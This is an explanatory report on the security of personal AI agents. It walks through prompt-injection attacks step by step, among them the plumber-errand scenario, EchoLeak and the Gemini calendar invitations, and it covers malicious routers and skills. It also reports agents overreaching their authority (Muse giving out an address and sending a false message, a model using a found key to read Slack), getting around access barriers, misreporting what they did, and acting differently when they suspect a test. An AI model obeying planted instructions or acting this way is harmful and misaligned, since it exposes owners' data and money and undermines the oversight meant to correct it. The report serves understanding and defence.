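About 2% of the routers inserted code. A user choosing one router is unlikely to pick one of these, but the rate is high for a service that can read and alter everything an agent does. The true rate in this sample may be higher, since a router that attacks selectively can avoid inserting code during a test. The rate may be lower among established companies, because the sample was weighted heavily towards free services.

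*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study of more expensive services, found less to worry about. It compared the official services with 20 routers that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both.

| Check | Result in the first round |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers to factual questions | Differed from the official model at 7 of 10 cheaper routers and 2 of 10 others |
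| Harmful additions to code and set-up instructions | None confirmed in 3,332 answers |
| Obedience to an instruction not to use tools | 4 routers returned tool calls anyway |
| Size of identical requests, as reported for billing | 5 routers reported 4,200 to 60,000 more tokens (word fragments) than the official service |

Wu and colleagues found no harmful additions, but this does not contradict Liu and colleagues' findings. Wu and colleagues sent separate, harmless requests, with no login keys to steal and no agent to carry out the answers, so they would not have triggered an attack that waits for either. The extra tokens could mean that a router added hidden text to the request or inflated the count to charge more, and the researchers could not tell which from outside.

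The results also changed within weeks. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of router and model, and seven had gained or lost a warning for inaccurate answers. None of the routers returned a forbidden tool call the second time. A buyer who checks a router once therefore knows little about how it will behave next month. No such test could detect a router that only stores the owner's messages, because the answers would look normal.

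An honest router may also be exposed, because it may buy its access from someone less careful. Liu and colleagues put weakly secured decoys online, which received traffic totaling 2 billion billed tokens. This traffic exposed 99 login credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running in a fully autonomous mode, without a person approving each action.

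Providers could make tampering easy to detect by digitally signing each tool call, and the client would check the signature before acting. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) reports that Liu and colleagues found no major provider that does this. They also tested four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, and found that none checks for a signature. A signature would show only that the tool call came from the provider unchanged. A third-party model may still carry a hidden trigger that makes it act for an attacker. In *AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the icon of an ordinary phone notification.

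### The reported mix-ups at Meta

A provider can also fail with no outsider involved. Several of the internal posts that Paul reviewed came from Meta employees who feared that Muse was confusing their accounts with other people's. Muse had messaged them about a childcare request they had not made, career advice they had not sought and products they had not ordered. One employee was getting regular fishing updates on tides and weather when Muse added the balances of two bank accounts, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He wrote that he had never told Muse about any bank account and feared that the figures were someone else's.

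Meta's spokesperson replied that many of these messages were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that the company had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real.

Both explanations are plausible. Language models readily invent exact figures, so an amount given to the cent could still be made up. Mix-ups between accounts also happen at large companies. In March 2023, OpenAI confirmed that a software bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. Meta's separate virtual machines make a mix-up less likely, but they would not prevent one caused by an error in a part of the system that all the agents share. Meta's spokesperson also offered an explanation for only "many" of the messages, not all of them.

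Meta could probably find out whether the balances were real by searching its records for a customer who had both on that day. The employee could not do this, even though he worked there, and an ordinary user has even less information. Asking Muse where it got the figures would not help much, since agents' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. If the balances were real, a stranger's finances had leaked, and that stranger would have no way of finding out. If Muse invented them, its users have to doubt its other figures.

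In a report similar to the Muse reports, Barrett said in September 2026 that AI agents had leaked images belonging to ChatGPT users.

### The case for hosting

Most owners would not protect their data better by themselves. A large provider can pay for security staff and outside testers. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI announced an exercise in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's own models to look for weaknesses in its defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes further protections, including monitoring of models in use and safeguards that block some requests. These are the company's accounts of its own work, and they do not show how many attacks it stops. But an individual who runs a server at home usually has nothing comparable, and the traffic that reached Liu and colleagues' decoys shows how easily data goes to the wrong place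 when people set up their own connections.

Hosting also makes repairs faster, because a fix on the provider's servers reaches every customer at once, while each OpenClaw owner has to install an update. But the provider can change the agent's behaviour just as quickly, and customers can't test the new version first.

A host can also detect abuse that no single customer would notice. 新智元's *OpenAI官宣：你的数据一字不留！* (2026) explains why, in June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days when business customers used its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Each version looks harmless alone, so the attack becomes visible only when software compares them. To make that comparison, the provider must keep data that a privacy-minded customer would want deleted. After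 customers complained, Anthropic said they could store the data in their own cloud accounts.

OpenAI is trying to get the same benefit without reading the content. In August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns of abuse across a customer's requests while the data stays in encrypted storage the customer controls. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the company sees only an alert's category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. OpenAI designed the system for API customers. The messages a Dot reads for someone with a personal account remain under the consumer terms.

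## How can an outsider take control of someone's agent?

An attacker can take control of an agent by planting text in something it reads, such as an email, a web page, a shared document or a calendar invitation. This attack, called prompt injection, doesn't require breaking into the owner's device or the company's servers. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, coined the term in September 2022.

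### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

At each step of the agent loop, the model receives everything the client sends as one long sequence and bases its next action on all of it. An email from a stranger therefore reaches the model through the same channel as the owner's request.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types as their name, a visitor can type part of a command instead and make the database run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. Today's commercial language models don't separate instructions from data as strictly.

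Developers add markers that show where the owner's message ends and an email begins, and they train the model to ignore instructions in the email. This usually works, but the model learns this behavior from examples and can fail on text unlike any of them.

Training the model to ignore every request in an email would not work either, because what an agent reads has to affect what it does. The plumber's email asks for an $80 deposit to a particular account, and the owner wants the agent to pay it. A stranger's email might ask the agent to forward the owner's bank notices, which the owner would not want. The model has to judge from context which requests the owner would want it to carry out.

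An attacker can also deceive an agent without prompt injection. A fraudster might send a convincing invoice with the wrong account number, and an agent might pay it for the same reason a busy clerk would. Prompt injection is more flexible because it lets the attacker replace the owner's task with a different one.

### An attack on the plumber's errand

An attack on the agent that is booking the plumber could go like this:

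1. The attacker sends the owner an email that mentions a plumbing quote, so that it is likely to appear when the agent searches the mailbox. The email also contains text written to look like an instruction to the agent.
2. The agent searches for the plumber's message and opens both emails. The client sends their contents to the hosted model along with the owner's request.
3. The model treats the planted text as part of its task and proposes an extra action, such as forwarding a password-reset message to an outside address.
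4. The client forwards the message. The email service accepts this, because the request comes from software that the owner has authorised.
5. The agent returns to the errand, books the plumber, pays the deposit and reports that it has finished.

The attacker needs the owner's email address and a rough guess at what the agent will search for, but no password or malware. The owner doesn't have to open the email. The attack can still fail if a spam filter removes the email, the search doesn't find it, the model ignores the planted text, or the client asks for approval before forwarding anything.

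### Willison's three conditions for data theft

In June 2025 Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. The plumber's errand meets all three.

| Condition | In the plumber's errand | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The mailbox, calendar and payment account | Let the agent read only the plumber's emails |
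| Untrusted content | Any email from a stranger | Let the agent read only emails from known contacts |
| A way to send data out | Replying, forwarding, inviting someone to an appointment, opening a web page | Block outgoing messages and web requests |

Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft, but also takes away something people want from a personal agent. An email connector with full scope meets all three by itself.

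The third condition is the hardest to check, because data can leave in ways that don't look like sending. To open a web page, a browser sends the page's address to the server that hosts it. If an attacker gets the agent to open an address on the attacker's server with a bank balance added to the end, the server receives the balance as part of the request. Even an agent that can only read may leak data this way if it can load web pages.

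The conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker who wants the agent to make a payment or delete a file doesn't need to get any data out, so it's enough that the agent reads untrusted content and can take the action.

### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found a practical example in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. They reported the flaw to Microsoft in early 2025 and published it that June under the name EchoLeak.

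The attack started with an email to an employee, who did not have to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot's search could retrieve the attacker's email along with confidential documents. Text in the email made the model include an image in its answer and put confidential information in the image's web address. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the information out.

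Microsoft already had a filter to detect prompt injection and another to remove suspicious links, and the researchers got around both. Copilot could leak data without permission to send email, because displaying a picture was enough. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said the flaw had not affected any customers.

### Calendar invitations to Gemini

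In August 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair presented a set of attacks on Google's Gemini assistant in a paper called *Invitation Is All You Need*. They sent the target a calendar invitation containing planted text. The attack began when the target asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as what was on the calendar that week, and Gemini read the invitation to answer it.

The effects depended on what the target had connected to Gemini. In demonstrations, the researchers had it delete appointments, start a video call, and switch on a boiler and open the shutters in a home with connected appliances. They also used it to obtain email contents and the target's location. In some versions, Gemini acted only after the target typed something harmless like "thanks". This delay between reading the invitation and acting on it made the attack harder to block.

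The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025. By the time they published, Google had introduced more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of planted text. Google said it knew of no criminal use of the technique.

Both companies made the known attacks harder, but their assistants still read emails and invitations from strangers because people use them for that. Planted text may also stay in an agent's memory and affect later tasks.

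### Exposed gateways and malicious skills in OpenClaw

OpenClaw gives attackers more ways in, partly because its owners set it up themselves. Its gateway, a program that runs continuously, passes messages between the agent and apps such as Telegram, WhatsApp and Discord. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* that the gateway is also where OpenClaw checks who may give the agent instructions. If an owner leaves the gateway open to the internet without a proper login, a stranger can tell the agent what to do. The model's resistance to prompt injection then helps little, because the stranger's message appears to come from the owner.

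An outsider can also take control through a skill, an add-on that teaches the agent a task. A skill usually consists of written instructions, sometimes with program code. OpenClaw users share skills through an online directory called ClawHub. In February 2026, the company Koi Security reported finding hundreds of malicious skills there. Many were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and their set-up instructions led users to install software that steals passwords.

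A malicious skill is more dangerous than a malicious email because the owner chose to install it. Developers train models to resist instructions in a stranger's email, but an agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill. Any code in the skill can also run with the agent's permissions. Checking a skill once is not enough if its publisher can change it later.

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July 2026 for reports of security problems. Two language models picked out 1,218 posts that might concern security, and human reviewers kept 162. They also examined 358 issues labelled security-related in OpenClaw's public code repository and kept the 180 that described a concrete problem. Developers had already closed 137 of those 180.

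The researchers then matched the reports to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and counted 521 weaknesses of 59 types. Most involved poor access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection or unsafe execution of commands. One Reddit post described an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, passwords stored in plain text and inadequate logs. These weaknesses are more dangerous together, because a stranger who gets in through the gateway could read the passwords and leave little trace.

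Akhond and colleagues did not test whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses. The counts also don't measure how common the problems are, because people are more likely to post when something worries them, and nobody knows how many run OpenClaw safely without posting. The study is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes owners and developers make. Many of these mistakes also occur in older software, and a model that resisted every injection would not correct them.

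### What OpenClaw and its variants do with dangerous instructions

In an April 2026 study, Wang and colleagues tested what an attacker could get OpenClaw to do, along with five products based on it, mostly from Chinese technology companies. They wrote 205 test cases in 13 categories that follow the stages of a typical computer break-in, from scouting a network to stealing data and disrupting the system. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

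| Agent | All cases | Scouting a target | Obtaining passwords and keys | Sending data out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | 16.0% | 50.0% | 7.1% | 0% |
| OpenClaw | 19.4% | 71.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ArkClaw | 29.6% | 50.0% | 21.4% | 13.3% |
| KimiClaw | 40.8% | 100% | 14.3% | 0% |
| AutoClaw | 49.5% | 92.9% | 57.1% | 13.3% |
| QClaw | 54.9% | 100% | 85.7% | 80.0% |

The test cases appear to be risky instructions given directly to the agent, so the results don't show how often an attacker would succeed by planting text in an email. They come closer to measuring what happens after the model has accepted the attacker's text as an instruction or a stranger has reached an open gateway.

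The high rates for scouting should also be read with care, because many of these cases involve commands that administrators use every day, such as those that list network connections or the files in a folder. An agent that refused them all would be bad at repairing a computer. Sending the owner's data to an outsider is harder to excuse, and QClaw did this in 80% of the cases.

The agents ran on different models, so the table doesn't fairly rank the clients, meaning the software around the models. In the table, for example, OpenClaw used GPT-5.4 mini and QClaw used Claude Sonnet 4. The study also tested OpenClaw and KimiClaw with the same model, Kimi K2.5, which allows a better comparison. When attacks tried to spread from one machine to others, they succeeded 8.3% of the time on OpenClaw and 66.7% on KimiClaw. That category has only about a dozen cases, but the gap is large enough to suggest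 that the client matters as well as the model.

Simple filters gave limited protection. KimiClaw's web interface rejects messages that contain certain sensitive terms, such as the location of a well-known system file. Across the products, agents often protected well-known targets, such as the file that holds a system's encrypted passwords, but gave less protection to command histories and configuration files, where people often leave passwords in readable form.

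### Current attack success rates

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark released in late 2026 by the security company PromptArmor, compares models from different developers on the same attacks. PromptArmor took realistic office tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, and inserted attacks modelled on ones the company had found in real products. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without permission. All the models ran at medium reasoning effort.

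| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

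The leaderboard includes GPT-6 Astra, which Dots used at launch, but not GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship. The margins of error overlap for neighbouring models at the top, so the order of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could be due to chance, but the gap between those two and Grok 4.5 is too large for that. Someone who chooses their own model for OpenClaw can therefore change their risk a great deal by switching to another.

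PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and advertises how often the attacks in its benchmark succeed against leading models, so it has a reason to select attacks that work. The benchmark also uses office tasks, and an agent that handles one person's email and shopping may face different attacks.

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. These results can be very different from PromptArmor's. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. In PromptArmor's test, attacks on the same model succeeded 10.0% of the time.

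All three figures may be correct, because results depend on how good the attacks are, what the agent is doing and how many attempts the attacker gets. They also depend on whether the test includes the developer's safeguards, such as a filter that scans web pages before the model reads them. Anthropic's browser result is for its own software, while PromptArmor used its own attacks on long office tasks.

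Results for one model can vary just as much within a single developer's tests. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, 200 attempts at an attack all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards.

Similarly, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates in OpenAI's tests when the attacker's text came directly through the chat, and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content. The higher rates matter more to the owner of a personal agent, because strangers can seldom type into the owner's chat but can easily send an email.

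### Why a 1% success rate still matters

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Reducing the rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts, which take little effort if each one is an email, would bring it back to about 63%.

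Real attempts are not fully independent, because a near-copy of an email that failed today will probably fail tomorrow. If attempts on Opus 4.6 were independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would give an attacker an 86% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and near certainty in 200. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's test, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Every attempt evidently failed in some of the test situations. Assuming independence therefore exaggerates the danger, but repetition still more than quadrupled the success rate without safeguards.

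Attackers can also open their own account with the same hosted model, practise until an attack works, and only then send it to a victim. This can work better than repeating attempts at random.

An attacker who does not care which owner falls victim can send one email to many people. If a million agents read it and each has a 0.1% chance of following the instructions planted in it, the average is 1,000 victims. Agents that share a hosted model also share its weaknesses, so their outcomes may not be independent. The average is still 1,000, but a given email may fail against nearly all of them or work against a great many. The provider may notice a large attack and block it for everyone, though probably not before it has reached some agents.

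### Can developers eliminate prompt injection?

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The main reason is that a model receives instructions and data through the same channel, and training can only make it less likely to confuse the two.

Attackers can also study a defence before they attack it. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. The researchers designed new attacks for each defence, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who adapts to it.

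Still, models have improved quickly. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, compares Opus 4.6 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Screen control, one attempt, extended thinking | 17.8% | 0.43% |
| Browser, without safeguards | 80.4% | 0.7% |
| Browser, with safeguards | 7.4% | 0% |

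The rate for screen control fell by a factor of about 40. Better safeguards can't explain the fall in the second row, because that test had none. Results also improved over more than one release. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, at 2.6%, and Opus 5 later beat it with 2.0%.

Anthropic reported these results for its own models, but PromptArmor found large improvements at other companies. OpenAI's rate fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and Meta's fell from 38.6% for Muse Spark 1.1 to 15.2% for Muse Wonder. But newer models are not always safer. Claude Fable 5.2 did no better than Opus 5, and Moonshot's rate rose from 31.4% for Kimi K3 to 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

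The headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in the browser is stronger than the test can support. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 scenarios, but its true failure rate could still be around 2%. The scenarios were also not a random sample of real attacks, since real attackers look for whatever the testers missed.

The evidence so far favours OpenAI's view for defences that depend on the model's own judgement. Attack success rates have fallen a long way in the best models and may well fall further, but passing tests cannot rule out an attack that nobody has tried yet. A firmer guarantee would require software outside the model that blocks certain actions whatever the model proposes. Banks and employers manage the similar risk of people falling for fraudulent emails without expecting to remove it, but an employee who falls for one usually exposes a single organisation, while a weakness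 in a popular hosted model exposes everyone whose agent uses it.

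## Why do agents do things their owners did not authorise, with no attacker involved?

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted a stranger's offer, gave out Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup. Within a day, the buyer came to the house late at night. Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was not there and knew nothing about the arrangement. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported the case for the Associated Press that October in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*.

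The buyer had not tricked the agent, since anyone collecting a keyboard needs an address. This is overreach, where an agent exceeds what its owner authorised with no attacker involved.

Soon after the incident, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reported that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Robb later learned that it had only used permissions he had already granted. He had chosen "always allow" when he first let Muse into his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address, but he had still expected the agent to check with him before it shared the address or accepted an offer.

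Muse also seems to have suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item. Meta acknowledged this error to the Associated Press but did not comment further, and it contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. Meta warns on its help pages that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions". Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

### Broad grants, lost instructions and ignored limits

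Muse gave out the address because Robb had granted it more permission than he realised. An owner may take "always allow" to mean that the agent can open Marketplace without asking each time, but the setting can also let the agent close a sale and give the buyer the address. Muse stayed within its permissions, so checking them would not have revealed a problem.

Robb did set a minimum price, but the agent did not keep to it. Meta has not explained why. The model may have misread the minimum, or the client may have left the minimum out of the information it sent with a later step.

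An agent can also understand its task and still pursue it past a limit it could have recognised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from a simulation of its employees' coding work. A user asked the model to find out why some notifications were arriving twice. The model looked in the settings of a running service, found the service's secret access key and used it to read Slack messages. Reading them may have helped with the problem, but the user had not given the model permission to use the key. Muse's "Yep, I'm here!" may be a similar case, since the message helped complete the sale but was false.

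The action alone often does not show which of these causes led to it. Suppose an agent pays the plumber $120 when the owner had agreed to $80. The owner may have approved all payments to plumbers without thinking about the amount. The agent may have lost track of the $80 limit, or it may have knowingly exceeded it to secure the appointment. The bank statement would look the same in all three cases, but the first calls for a narrower permission, the second for a more reliable model or client, and the third for an agent that stops and asks before exceeding a limit.

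An agent can overreach by reading data as well as by taking actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives the examples of an agent that calls an airport when the task does not require it, and one that reads the owner's bank activity to help with a travel budget. The owner may hear about the call from the airport, but nobody outside the agent's system is likely to notice an agent reading bank activity.

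### Early tests: OS-Harm and BLIND-ACT

OS-Harm (Kuntz et al., 2025) is a safety benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer. According to *OSGuard* (2026), a later benchmark, OS-Harm covers three kinds of harm: deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection, and misbehaviour by the model. Only misbehaviour by the model includes overreach. OS-Harm used a language model to judge the agents' behaviour because fixed rules miss many of the ways an agent can cause harm.

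Later that year, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) argued in *Just Do It!?* that agents consistently tend to pursue a goal whether or not it is safe or possible, and that OS-Harm had treated misbehaviour as occasional mistakes. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on simulated Linux computers, 30 for each of three patterns of this behaviour. A judge model recorded whether the agent set out to do something undesirable and whether it fully carried it out. The table gives averages for nine models.

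| Pattern | Example | Set out to do it | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring context | Sharing meeting notes with colleagues when the file also contains private notes | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessing when a request is ambiguous | Running a script to tidy a folder when there are two scripts and the wrong one deletes every file | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Pursuing a contradictory or impossible goal | "Protecting" confidential files by giving everyone full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |

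These rates are far higher than an owner would see in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour. Some tasks also test the agent's judgement more than whether it stays within its authority. An agent that makes confidential files accessible to everyone, as the owner asked, has followed a bad instruction without exceeding it. The ambiguous requests are closer to overreach, because the agent makes a choice that the owner never made.

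The agents' written reasoning showed that some had noticed the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000 GB partition was unrealistic on a 54 GB disk, then tried to create it because the user had asked. Adding a general instruction to pause and reflect before each step cut the rate at which Claude Opus 4 set out to do something undesirable from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's rate from 84.4% to 44.4%. These models are now well out of date, but newer tests have found the same weakness at lower rates.

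### How often agents overreached in 2026

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark that measures overreach by agents. The researchers expanded 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the owner's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions the instruction does not authorise. An agent overreaches if it takes any of the unauthorised actions, even if no harm follows. For example, if the owner asks which emails could be deleted, an agent that deletes them has overreached, even if they were all junk.

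The test software did not block unauthorised actions, but every task could be completed without them, and the agent could ask a simulated owner questions. The tests covered four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three clients. Agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, effort and client.

The one-in-five figure cannot be taken as the rate for everyday errands, because the tasks come from known failures and each one puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. However, the benchmark counts only the actions on its list, so it misses any overreach that the researchers did not foresee.

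The comparisons within the benchmark are more informative than the overall rate:

- **Ability:** Three of the four models completed about 95% of their tasks, but a higher completion rate did not go with less overreach. GLM 5.3 finished almost everything and had some of the highest overreach rates.
- **Reasoning effort:** Agents overreached in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.
- **Stakes:** In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorised action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it would not. The difference was not statistically significant.
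- **Attackers:** In 87 other pairs, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when the pressure came from planted malicious text and 23.5% when it came from ordinary circumstances.

The last result suggests that training a model to resist prompt injection does not teach it to respect its owner's limits in general. The model may learn to recognise text that looks like an attack but still exceed those limits when nothing looks suspicious.

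OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, the model that Dots used at launch, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. It used simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software, and deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. The table shows how often the model caused an unwanted outcome, first without and then with a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions about when to stop for the user's approval.

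| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Private data disclosed | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor, even without the policy. The policy helped the older model a lot and GPT-6 Astra only a little, which suggests that it already stopped in many of the situations the policy describes. The policy did not reduce GPT-6 Astra's disclosures of private data.

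OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks to estimate how the models would behave in normal work. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, of a kind that users would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 tasks for GPT-6 Astra, or about one in 1,600, and in 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate may differ for personal errands, and a monitor can miss misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected a test, since its written reasoning mentioned that possibility in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI left out those tasks, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse in one category, searching for passwords and keys more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

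### Agents follow stated limits better than implied ones

Several of these tests suggest that agents usually respect a limit when it is stated, but do much worse when they have to infer it.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of requests that were identical except for a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code never went out of scope when the paragraph was included, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. The paper concludes that a safety test that states the limits in the request measures whether the agent can follow a rule, and is weak evidence of whether it can work out what the owner would want.

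The UK AI Security Institute found a similar gap in GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card. In simulated hacking exercises, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding partly to models treating an action as allowed unless it is clearly prohibited.

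This assumption works badly for a personal agent, because owners do not state most of the limits they expect it to follow. Someone who asks an agent to book a plumber is unlikely to add that it should not read their medical letters or tell the plumber when the house will be empty.

Agents may try to get around even a stated limit when it comes from the software rather than the user. In another OpenAI test, models ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that would normally stop some of these attempts.

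### Will better models solve the problem?

Better models should lose or misread instructions less often. An agent that keeps track of a minimum price over a long negotiation would not have offered Robb's item for $100 less. The large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra also shows that developers can train models to overstep less often, at least in the situations they test.

But a more capable model can be worse at staying within its authority. One example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in late September 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, says the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks from start to finish without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and worse at what OpenAI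 calls "scope authorization". It would push ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

One model is not enough to establish a trend, but the two models came from the same company within weeks of each other, and the one that needed less help also asked for permission less often. Training a model to finish tasks alone could plausibly have this side effect, because stopping to ask can look like a failure to finish. OpenAI has not confirmed that this was the cause.

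The evidence on persistence, meaning how long an agent keeps working, is mixed. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated time budgets ranging from four minutes to a year. The model tried to get around warnings in 17.2% of runs with the shortest budget and 15.0% with the longest, so more time did not make it more likely to do so. The one-year result is weak evidence because the model may have put less effort into those tasks.

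A long series of tasks led to more violations. OpenAI had Dots work through seven or twelve related tasks in a row, and their permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so. Dots committed no severe violations, but the share of runs with a moderate one, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, rose from 8.6% with seven tasks to 19.7% with twelve. If every task carried the same independent risk, the rate over twelve tasks would be about 14% (1 − 0.914^(12/7)). The higher measured rate could be due to chance or to the agent confusing old permissions with new ones. In a separate test, Dots adjusted correctly in all 17 cases where someone explicitly changed a permission partway through a task.

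A personal agent may run for months, so this kind of confusion will probably occur more often than a test of single tasks would show. An owner who lets an agent share their address with one buyer on Monday may not want it to give the address to another on Friday.

Better models help least when owners have granted more access than they realise. A model could still infer that an owner probably wouldn't want a stranger to have their address, and ask first. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the owner before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, client, reasoning effort and type of task. This does not prove that asking prevented the overreach, since agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are easier to see.

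Whether an agent asks before acting also depends on its client. Qu and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in several coding clients, and its rate of out-of-scope actions ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%. The rate was lowest in OpenHands, which stops and asks before continuing. A company can therefore reduce overreach by changing the client instead of waiting for a better model, although how well this works for a personal agent depends on whether owners read the questions. Even a very careful model may not ask if its owner has already chosen "always allow".

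## Can files and records be trusted after an agent has worked on them?

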